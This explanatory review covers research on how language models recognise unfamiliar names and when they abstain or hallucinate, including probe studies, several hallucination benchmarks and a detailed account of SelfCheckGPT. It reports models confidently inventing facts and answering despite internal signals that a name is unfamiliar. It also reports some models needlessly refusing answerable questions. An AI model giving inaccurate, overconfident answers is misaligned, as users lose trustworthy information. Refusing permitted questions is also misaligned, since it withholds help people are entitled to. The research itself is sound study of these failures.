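In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how recognising an entity might affect whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers. The model is a commercial one from Anthropic, where the researchers worked. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million features, which are units that are easier to interpret than the model's own, and traced which features promoted or inhibited others on a given prompt. They then checked the result by changing the corresponding features in the real model.

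One prompt was about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. The model completed the plain sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model replied with an apology and said that it couldn't find a record of him.

In the chat, the researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default. An unfamiliar name strengthens them. For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". On this account, the model abstains unless it has a signal of recognition.

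The interventions mostly supported this. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model abstain about Jordan, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

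### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A mechanism like this can fail when a model recognises the name but doesn't know the fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

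The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model abstained. So the model's recognition of Karpathy seems to have let it answer a question about his papers, although it couldn't recall one.

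This is a single example, but *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem on a larger scale. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text. This association gives the right answer when the question is where he taught law, but the wrong one when it is where he was born. Cheang and colleagues examined whether such errors look different from correct recall inside the model.

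They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual sentences to complete, and it got 8,787 wrong. For each error, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as "associated", meaning that it depended heavily on the name. Of the errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated. The researchers then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

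| Signal | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Some of this gap may arise because the researchers used the model's internal processing to sort the errors. But Wikipedia page views, which they didn't use for sorting, show the same pattern. Detectors of this kind seem to measure whether the model is using stored information about a subject, which it can do even when its answer is wrong.

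Associated errors are more common on popular subjects, where a familiarity check would raise no alarm. For the least popular subjects, about 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were other errors. For the most popular, 14% were associated errors and 34% were other errors, so almost three in ten mistakes were associated. The remaining mistakes show that a model can also have learned too little about a famous subject to form a strong association with the answer.

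The same difference affected attempts to train the model to abstain. Cheang and colleagues trained it to decline 1,000 prompts that had led to other errors while still answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that led to other errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly, so the training was no better at stopping associated errors than correct answers. Training directly on associated errors raised the 28% only to 33%.

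A signal about the whole question may predict wrong answers somewhat better than one about the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions that were more active before wrong answers than before right ones, excluding questions the model declined to answer. In Gemma 2B, an earlier and smaller model, the best direction reached an AUROC of 0.732. That is useful but far from reliable, and below the scores above 0.9 that are common for separating known from unknown names. On ordinary text, this direction was active in sentences about missing information, such as one saying a fire's cause was still under investigation.

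### Having a familiarity signal and acting on it

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) examined newer models and a wider range of names. The dataset has 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, spread evenly across ten levels of popularity on Polish Wikipedia, plus 240 invented ones. Brzezinka tested twelve models from the Bielik and PLLuM families, which are adapted to Polish, and the multilingual Gemma-4 and Qwen3 families. For each model, Brzezinka used a probe (a simple classifier) to read the activations at the last token of a question such as "Who is this person?", before the model had written anything.

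The probes separated real from invented names in every model family, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 for the largest model in each. A classifier given only the letters of the name reached 0.79, so spelling could explain much of this separation, but not all of it.

How closely a real entity's score tracked its popularity depended on the model. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.28 to 0.57 in the models adapted to Polish, and at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Two of the PLLuM models started from general-purpose models, and training on Polish text raised their correlations from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36. More exposure to a subject area thus seems to make the score track popularity more closely, while a larger model size doesn't necessarily do so. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the probe's score indicates whether a Polish writer exists, but little about how well known the writer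 is.

Whether an entity exists is a poor guide to whether the model knows facts about it. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 240 real entities and had another model grade them. Qwen3-14B gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of them. The next table compares the probe with semantic entropy, a check applied after generation that measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning.

| Model | Probe, real or invented | Probe, right or wrong answers | Semantic entropy, right or wrong answers |
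|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

On average, semantic entropy predicts errors better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.70 for the probe. However, the whole difference comes from Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four that ever abstained. The grader often marked its abstentions as correct answers, and most of them concerned unfamiliar people, so the probe got the blame for predicting errors that the model had avoided. Without Gemma-4-12B, both methods average 0.80. (Qwen3's 0.91 is very uncertain, as it depends on those 7 entities.)

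Brzezinka also calculated the average error rate if a system answered only the questions that each method ranked as safest. Averaged across the models, all four detectors that run after generation beat the probe on this measure. Without Gemma-4-12B, only semantic entropy still does, with an error rate of 0.817 against the probe's 0.825. Waiting for the answer therefore helped only slightly in this study, and it took more computation. Semantic entropy needed five sampled answers and another model to group them, while the probe needed one pass through the question.

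The other three models never abstained in 1,600 answers each, including 400 about people and places that don't exist. They answered even though their activations indicated that a name was unfamiliar.

Even in Gemma-4-12B, familiarity is only part of what determines abstention. The model declined to answer far more often about people than about cities. In an earlier set of athletes, the familiarity signal predicted fairly well which famous athletes the model would decline to discuss. Among obscure and invented athletes, the signal was little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6, while activations in later layers predicted abstention with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The model may detect familiarity at one stage and determine whether to abstain at a later one.

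Steering supports the idea that the first stage can affect the second. Without steering, Gemma-4-12B abstained on 24% of the famous athletes and 73% of the others. Pushing its activations towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on the famous athletes to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" lowered abstention on the others to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Steering by the same amount in random directions never made it abstain and often turned its output into nonsense. Brzezinka notes that the steering acted on every token, not just at the end of the question, so it doesn't prove that the model's own familiarity signal normally controls abstention.

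An entity's popularity, or the fact that its name is invented, only indirectly indicates whether a model has seen it. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) used the Pythia models, whose training text is public, and searched that text for a sample of their real and invented names. The typical real name appeared more than a hundred times, and the typical invented name at most twice. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, probes distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9.

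Srinivas and colleagues then tested whether the models became less specific about unfamiliar names. A person who doesn't know where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can still say "in his home country", which is vague but true. The models overwhelmingly gave specific answers for real and invented names alike. On average, the larger ones even assigned a higher probability to a wrong specific ending than to a correct general one. This is not surprising, because Pythia models are base models, with no training to be helpful or honest in a chat. But it shows that a familiarity signal can exist without any tendency to withhold specific answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly named a sport for Michael Batkin when it was only continuing a sentence.

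The kind of fact requested matters too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented subjects, using 15 relations such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country. All the subjects should have been unfamiliar, yet the models made up answers much more often for some relations than for others. The researchers suspected that this depends on how easily a model can get from a subject to a plausible answer. To measure it, they took real entities and fitted a linear map from the activations for a subject, s, to the activations for the answer, o:

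o ≈ W s + b

The better the map worked on entities it hadn't been fitted to, the more often the model invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 across the four models. The map worked well for countries and constellations and less well for chief executives. For example, invented answers placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States and the non-existent star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. A score based only on the name "Tedoso Hall" would miss the influence of the attribute requested, because it would be the same whether the user asked for the hall's country or its architect.

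Fifteen relations is a small sample, and a simpler explanation is that countries and constellations are easy to guess because they come from short lists. Controls by Lu and colleagues suggest that this isn't the full explanation, but they can't fully separate the two. Lu and colleagues also told the models to answer with a single short phrase, which may well have discouraged them from abstaining.

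## Do models hold back when asked about things they do not know?

Most users never see a model's activations, so they rely on its answers to show when it doesn't recognise a name. Several benchmarks measure how often models abstain without any added detector. The results depend heavily on the question's wording, the model's training and whether its instructions mention abstaining.

### Names that do not exist

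The questions in *PhantomBench* are about terms and entities that don't exist, so any details a model gives about them are made up. The researchers built the terms from real ones in medicine, science and law, replacing half the words with words from other terms or with blends. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", and turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They made the entities by combining common patterns from real names, such as "Battle for", with rarer words, such as "Wagner".

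Recombining words can produce a real name by accident, so the researchers searched for all 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 28% that appeared at least once. They also removed some entities so that no pattern was too common, which left 62,411 concepts (36,901 terms and 25,510 entities). The search would have missed names coined after 2023 and names that appear only in a slightly different form. In a sample of 2,260 concepts, a model with web search judged that 4.6% existed, and 6.9% had a variant in Dolma. Leaving out either group hardly changed the results.

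Two people rated samples of the names and found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but the invented entities were less specific than real ones. Some of these entities, such as "Hama Battle of Fort", look garbled, which may make it easier for a model to detect that something is wrong.

The main questions were whether the thing exists, what it means, and what date and place are associated with it. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for context or suggested that the user meant something else. On 120 replies, the judge agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that weren't abstentions.

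This rate leaves out some false statements, because a model can abstain and still make something up. The researchers read 64 abstentions and found false claims about related things in 11 of them. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Qwen 3 8B replied that there didn't seem to be a well-documented event of that name. It then added an apparently invented story about a derailment near Atlanta airport that grounded a Delta plane.

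### Does it exist, and what does it mean?

The researchers tested 23 models, but ran only six of them, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on the whole benchmark. On average, these six failed to abstain on 16.2% of questions about whether something exists, 22.0% of questions about dates, 28.7% of questions about places, and 33.4% of questions about what something means. Across all four kinds of question, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

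Asking what something means, or asking for its date or place, assumes that it exists. The researchers conclude that models are more likely to make things up when a question makes this assumption. This holds for five of the six models. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest overall rate of making things up. It failed to abstain on 10.0% of questions about whether something exists, but on only 1.4% of questions about dates and 4.0% of those about places.

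How much a model can infer from the name probably also matters. "Levamisole dermatitis", one of the invented terms, combines a drug with a skin inflammation, so a model can interpret it sensibly without having seen it before. The judge should count that interpretation as a hallucination unless the model hedges it. The words give no hint of a date, however. An invented name can also suggest a location, as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" does.

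The researchers tested more models on smaller samples. The table gives hallucination rates, in per cent, for some of them on 1,200 invented entities.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
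| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B rarely accepted that an invented entity existed when asked directly. But when asked where the entity was located, it failed to abstain four times out of five. So the model could usually doubt that the entity was real, but seldom did when the question assumed it was.

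Larger and newer models don't reliably abstain more. Qwen 3 generally improved from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then got much worse at 32 billion. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a higher rate than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four questions about entities and three of the four about terms.

Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma 4B had a hallucination rate of 47%, compared with 90% for the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B, another medical model, had a rate of 76%, compared with 67% for its general-purpose counterpart. On invented legal terms, the legal model SaulLM 7B had a rate of 90%, compared with 64% for its counterpart. Perhaps some of this training taught the models to write like specialists without teaching them which terms specialists use.

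### Training a model to reason

GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its high rates could come from this or from many other differences between it and the other models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison between two reasoning models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1, and the ordinary chat model that each was built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when a question had no definite answer. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. When a word problem lacked a necessary detail, they often made one up and solved the problem.

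Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the models after each stage of training, which helps to locate the cause. Abstention mostly improved during training on example replies and on preferences between replies, but got worse after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers discourages a model from admitting uncertainty, much as most benchmark scoring does.

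Doubt appeared more often in the reasoning than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models can fail to abstain even when their internal states indicate that a problem has no solution. Similarly, the models asked about invented Polish people answered even though their activations differed between invented and real names.

The effect of longer reasoning is less clear. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at different lengths, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning made the model's answers more accurate, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. In *PhantomBench*, by contrast, GPT-OSS had lower hallucination rates at medium effort than at low effort. But it often ran out of tokens at medium effort, and the researchers counted only the replies it finished. It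 finished only 25% of its replies to questions about where a term came from, so the lower rate there may just reflect which replies it completed.

Most of the questions in *AbstentionBench* are unanswerable for reasons other than unfamiliar entities, so the 24% figure also doesn't estimate how much more often reasoning models make things up about such entities. For example, one question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at a certain dose per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The experiment tests whether a model can detect a problem with a question. Detecting a gap in its own knowledge is related but may depend on different abilities. The two reasoning models also date from early 2025, and developers have had time to change their training methods since then.

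### Inviting the model to abstain

Most questions don't indicate that "I don't know" would be an acceptable answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's question) describing when to abstain could make models abstain more often. It worked for both ordinary and reasoning models, and didn't make them abstain much more on questions that had an answer.

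*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how much the wording of such an invitation matters. The test used 867 answerable questions from public datasets and 213 constructed to have no supported answer, such as who painted the mural "Northern Survey" in Alderport's civic hall. The prompt told nine models to choose between answering, admitting they didn't know, and refusing for policy reasons.

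The standard prompt told models to abstain only when the answer was unknown or couldn't be determined. With this prompt, Llama 3 8B abstained on 11% of the unanswerable questions. With a shorter prompt that began by telling the model to answer or explicitly abstain, it abstained on 73%, and its share of correct answers on the answerable questions fell only from 41% to 37%. So this model's failure to abstain under the standard prompt was largely a response to its instructions. The same change barely changed the overall score of Qwen 2.5 3B, so the effect depends on the model.

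A model might abstain on constructed unanswerable questions partly because it recognises their style, so a high abstention rate doesn't necessarily mean that it can detect gaps in its knowledge. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word and letter patterns, and it separated the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98. For example, the unanswerable questions used words such as "observatory" and "composer" more often.

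This is less of a problem with real entities. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew entities from Wikidata and asked 25 models for a short overview of each, including three specific facts. The system prompt told the models to say they couldn't answer if they didn't know the entity well enough. Abstention rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for GPT-OSS 20B. The rate was 2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10% for GPT-5 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.1.

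GPT-OSS 20B abstained more than any other model in this test, but it gave information about most of the invented entities in *PhantomBench*. The explicit invitation to abstain may well explain much of the change, though the questions also differ in other ways.

### Needless refusals

A model's abstention rate on things it doesn't know means little without its rate on things it does know. Qwen 3 8B abstained on all 213 unanswerable questions in *Know2Guess*, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters, did much better, abstaining on 94% of the unanswerable questions and 4% of the answerable ones. So did Qwen 3.5 9B, at 92% and 6%.

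Meng and colleagues call an abstention unnecessary if the dataset has an answer to the question, even if the model doesn't know that answer. When Qwen 3 8B answered such questions, it was right only 54% of the time, so some of its "unnecessary" abstentions probably prevented errors. To find out how many, one would have to make the model answer the questions it abstained on.

The same problem affects the claim by Robertson and colleagues that several models abstain too much. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS 20B each declined about half of the questions or more, which makes them less useful as reference works. But nobody checked whether the models could have answered those questions, and many of Wikidata's roughly 118 million entries are obscure.

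*PhantomBench* includes a better comparison, with real concepts that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. The models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on these common ones, so part of their good performance may come from general caution.

Some of these abstentions seem reasonable. With common concepts, models more often accepted that the concept existed but declined to give the requested detail. A scientific term may not have "started" in any particular place, so a model may be right not to name one. Counting these replies together with failures to recognise a common term will overstate how often models refuse needlessly.

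### Current models on real questions

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, and measures how often the model guessed on them instead of abstaining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − right answers)

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, at maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of these questions and the later GPT-6 Astra on 51%. Accuracy did not fall along with the guessing rate. Developers can therefore change this behaviour a great deal from one model to the next, though GPT-6 Astra still guessed about as often as it abstained.

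The share of questions a model answers correctly doesn't show how often it guesses on the rest. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers, behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean a model gives few wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and abstains on 16. Its hallucination rate is 24/40, or 60%. Another gets 20 right and 24 wrong, and abstains on 56. Its rate is 24/80, or 30%, though it gives as many wrong answers and far fewer right ones. In September 2026, the lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small presumably knows relatively little, so it must have abstained on many questions.

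These rates cannot be compared with those from *PhantomBench*, where abstaining is always the right response and every question counts toward the rate. The questions in AA-Omniscience are about real facts, and each model's rate leaves out the questions that model answered correctly, so the rates are based on different sets of questions. Models with better recall tend to be left with harder questions.

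The *Know2Guess* results show that a model can be good at declining questions about things that don't exist, yet almost never decline a question about real things when it doesn't know the answer. Mistral Small 3.2 failed to abstain on only 6% of the unanswerable questions, which corresponds to the rate in *PhantomBench*. On the answerable questions, it gave 383 right answers and 453 wrong ones, and abstained on 31. The AA-Omniscience formula gives a hallucination rate of 453/484, or 94%. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the two rates are 8% and 89%. Some of the answerable questions were multiple-choice, which encourages guessing, but the gap is still very large.

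### Deciding entity by entity

One way to use these findings is to ask a model whether an entity exists, and to ask further questions only if it answers yes. With this check, GPT-OSS 20B would answer at most 5% of the questions about where invented entities are, instead of 80%. *PhantomBench* didn't test this procedure, and it could also block questions about real entities that a model knows. In the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, current models sometimes denied being familiar with entities they knew well.

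Asking first would help less with names that sound real. Models gave information somewhat more often about invented concepts that closely resembled real ones, but the rank correlation was only about 0.2. *Know2Guess* includes questions built on an unsupported link between plausible elements, such as who received the Valewick Medal for a certain radio series. Familiar parts seem to mislead some models much more than others. Mistral Small 3.2 failed to abstain on 13 unanswerable questions, and 11 of them were of this kind, while Qwen 3.5 9B abstained on this kind more often than on questions about a single made-up name (93% against 87%).

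Results on invented concepts probably carry over to obscure real ones. *PhantomBench* compared abstention rates across eight models, two types of concept and four kinds of question. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for real concepts that appear at most 15 times in Dolma, but at only 0.31 with those for common concepts. The comparison did not test whether the models' answers about the rare concepts were true.

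Abstaining on unfamiliar entities does little to reduce errors about familiar ones. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each recognisably described the right entity in 38.8% of replies. Llama abstained in 31% and described something else in 30%, while Gemma abstained in 3% and described something else in 59%. So Llama's more frequent abstentions seem to have prevented many errors about what the entity was. But when Robertson and colleagues checked specific facts in the recognisable descriptions, both models had an error rate of about 52%.

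GPT-5, a much stronger model, shows the same pattern. When it attempted an answer, it failed to describe the right entity only 8% of the time, but its error rate for specific facts was 24%. These error rates include facts that a model left out, so they overstate how much it invented. Even so, many of the errors concern entities that the model had recognised, and the familiarity signals inside models also gave little warning of errors about such entities.

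Facts that changed after a model's training data ended are a further problem. On *AbstentionBench* questions about such facts, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the more accurate models tended to abstain less.

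## How does SelfCheckGPT find invented sentences by sampling again?

A model can recognise a person and still get the dates, employers and prizes in a biography wrong, so a check has to look for such errors in the text itself. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the response that the user would see, sends the same prompt to the model N more times at temperature 1, and compares each sentence of the original response with the N new ones. Each sentence gets a score, which is near 0 if the new responses support it and higher if they don't. The method is zero-resource, meaning it needs no external database, and black-box, meaning it needs only the model's text output.

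Suppose a model invents the claim that a minor politician was born in Leeds in 1948 and trained as a solicitor. New biographies sampled from the same model will probably give other towns, years and professions. But samples can also reorder true facts, reword them or leave them out. The hard part is deciding whether a sample of about 150 words supports a particular sentence.

### Five ways to compare a sentence with the samples

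Manakul and colleagues tried five comparisons. The first uses BERTScore, which turns words into vectors and calculates how similar two sentences are. For each sample, the program finds the sentence most similar to the one it is checking. The score is one minus the average of these similarities. One weakness is that two sentences can be very similar and still give different birth years.

The second version uses question answering. A program writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and answers each one twice, first from the main response and then from a sample. If the two answers differ, the score goes up.

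The third version builds a very simple language model, called an n-gram model, from word counts in the samples and the main response. Its best form counts single words and scores a sentence by its most surprising one:

score(i) = max_j [−log p(w_ij)]

Here w_ij is the j-th word of sentence i. In 21 biographies with about 3,900 words in total, a town name that appears once in each would score 5.2, and one that appears only once overall would score 8.3. The calculation takes little compute, but the score does not depend on what the sentence says about the town.

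The fourth version relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. A small classifier reads a sample S_n and the sentence r_i, and produces a raw score for entailment, z_e, and one for contradiction, z_c. The program turns these into a probability and averages it over the samples:

P(contradict | r_i, S_n) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

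score_NLI(i) = (1/N) Σ_n P(contradict | r_i, S_n)

This formula leaves out the neutral option, which matters when a sample doesn't mention the claim. Suppose the classifier gives 0.97 to neutral, 0.02 to entailment and 0.01 to contradiction. The formula returns 0.01/0.03, or 0.33, so the sentence looks fairly safe even though the sample hardly supports it. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, scored single claims using five models and two datasets. The probability of entailment, which accounts for the neutral option, worked better than this kind of ratio in all ten combinations of model and dataset.

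The fifth version gives a language model one sample and the sentence, and asks whether the sample supports the sentence. The answer x_in is 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else:

score_Prompt(i) = (1/N) Σ_n x_in

If the verdicts for four samples are yes, no, no and unclear, the score is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625. A false sentence that every sample repeats would score 0, just like a true one.

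Later papers use the name SelfCheckGPT for different versions, so their scores aren't always comparable. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) used the n-gram version, and *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) used the NLI version as a compromise between performance and compute. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tested the prompt and question-answering versions.

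### The test on GPT-3's biographies

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about each of 238 people and drew 20 samples per person. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences of the main passages and found 516 accurate sentences, 631 with minor inaccuracies and 761 with major ones. When two annotators disagreed about a sentence, the worse label counted.

The main test counts sentences with either kind of inaccuracy as false, which makes 73% of all sentences false. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100, for finding false sentences and for finding true ones. The last column gives results for a harder test, explained below.

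| Method | False sentences | True sentences | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 72.96 | 27.04 | 29.72 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, best result | 87.51 | 53.97 | 38.89 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 44.23 | 45.96 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 48.14 | 40.06 |
| SelfCheckGPT, single-word counts | 85.63 | 58.47 | 41.04 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.50 | 66.08 | 45.17 |
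| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.42 | 67.09 | 53.19 |

So many of the sentences are false that only 27 points separate guessing from a perfect result. The prompt version's 93.42 covers 76% of that distance, and the best score from token probabilities covers 54%. The NLI version also beat token probabilities at finding false sentences, but the BERTScore, question-answering and single-word versions did worse. Sampling therefore beat token probabilities on this task only when the program was good at comparing the texts.

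For the harder test, Manakul and colleagues dropped the passages in which every sentence had a major inaccuracy and counted only major inaccuracies as targets, which left 485 targets among 1,632 sentences. The prompt version scored 53.19, about a third of the way from the guessing score of 29.72 to a perfect 100.

Part of this drop comes from removing the easiest cases. If GPT-3 has no information about a person, its samples should conflict on almost everything, and a detector can do well by giving every sentence in the passage a high score. In the harder test, the detector must find the worst sentences in passages that GPT-3 got partly right.

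But the harder test also penalises detectors for flagging some false sentences. A sentence with a wrong birth year may count as a minor inaccuracy, which isn't a target in this test, so a detector loses points for giving it a high score. The test has 631 sentences with minor inaccuracies and 516 accurate ones. The result of 53.19 therefore probably understates how well the method separates true sentences from false ones in these passages.

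### Samples compared with a real reference

Manakul and colleagues also tested how much the method would improve if it could look facts up. They averaged the sentence scores for each passage and compared that average with the average of the human labels. With 20 samples, the prompt version's correlation was 78.32 out of 100. When they replaced the samples with the person's Wikipedia text, it rose to 85.90.

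The samples therefore provided most of the information that the reference did, at least for ranking whole passages. This is impressive because the labels depend on whether GPT-3's biography matches the facts, which should have given the reference an advantage. The result also shows that the judge makes mistakes even when it is given the right text.

However, ranking passages is easier than finding individual errors. A passage will have a high average score if GPT-3 has little information about the person it describes, and a low one if GPT-3 has a lot. A method could get a good correlation just by separating these two groups of people, without identifying which sentence is wrong in a mostly accurate biography.

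### How much of the work does the judge do?

The best version of SelfCheckGPT used ChatGPT to judge text by GPT-3, an older model. ChatGPT may have learned facts about these people that GPT-3 hadn't, and it could have used them to reject a false sentence regardless of the samples. The result would then partly measure ChatGPT's knowledge instead of GPT-3's consistency.

The NLI version is some evidence against this. Its classifier is small and trained only to compare texts, so it presumably knows little about the people in the biographies, yet it scored 92.50. Most of the signal in the main test therefore seems to come from the samples. But on the harder test, the NLI version scored 8 points lower than the prompt version. This might be because ChatGPT is better at reading the samples, or because it is using its own knowledge.

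Using a newer model as the judge made little difference to the main score. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, repeated the prompt version with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and got 93.60, or 93.38 with a more elaborate prompt that included examples and room for reasoning. But the score for finding true sentences rose from 67.09 with ChatGPT to 74.30 with Llama and the original prompt.

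*Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) considered text from a model that is unknown or no longer available, such as a blog post written by an unidentified chatbot. Three small models each wrote four alternative passages and judged GPT-3's sentences against them. The AUROC was 0.670 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.517 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.493 for Gemma 3 12B, so the last two were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the researchers asked the models whether each sentence was accurate, without any samples, the figures were 0.621, 0.606 and 0.537, so the samples made detection worse for Qwen and Gemma.

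This experiment used weaker judges and fewer samples than the original, so the source of the samples may not be the only reason for the poor results. But SelfCheckGPT depends on the samples coming from the model that wrote the text. If Gemma's biographies disagree with GPT-3's, this could just mean that Gemma doesn't know the person.

### Other models and questions

The original experiment covers only one model and one kind of text. Sawczyn and colleagues found no other dataset with repeated samples, so they built one from 460 responses by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B to a wide range of questions. Human annotators had already labelled these responses for an earlier project. OpenAI no longer offered the version of GPT-3.5 that wrote some of them, so the researchers took the samples for those from a later version.

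Only 21.7% of the 5,660 sentences in this dataset contain a hallucination. The prompt version scored 46.91 for finding them, and the NLI version scored 32.58. These scores are about 32% and 14% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. By this measure, the prompt version did about as well as on the harder biography test, but the NLI version did much worse than on the main biography test. The score of 93.42 is therefore a poor guide to how the method performs when most of the text is true.

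Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, applied the idea to the small on-device model that Apple makes available to app developers, who can see only the text it produces. When asked how confident it was, the model answered about 99% whether it was right or wrong. Pandey and colleagues drew five samples per question and measured how well agreement among them predicted correct answers. The AUROC was 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on mathematical word problems, compared with 0.555 and 0.680 for the best signals from a single answer.

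The system then abstained when the samples disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, the share of confident wrong answers fell from 57.3% to 4.9%. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but it answered only 28.2% of them. These percentages work out to 44 right and 59 wrong answers before the change, and 24 right and 5 wrong after it. The check therefore stopped 54 wrong answers but also withheld 20 correct ones. That could be worthwhile for medical questions but not for low-stakes ones such as trivia.

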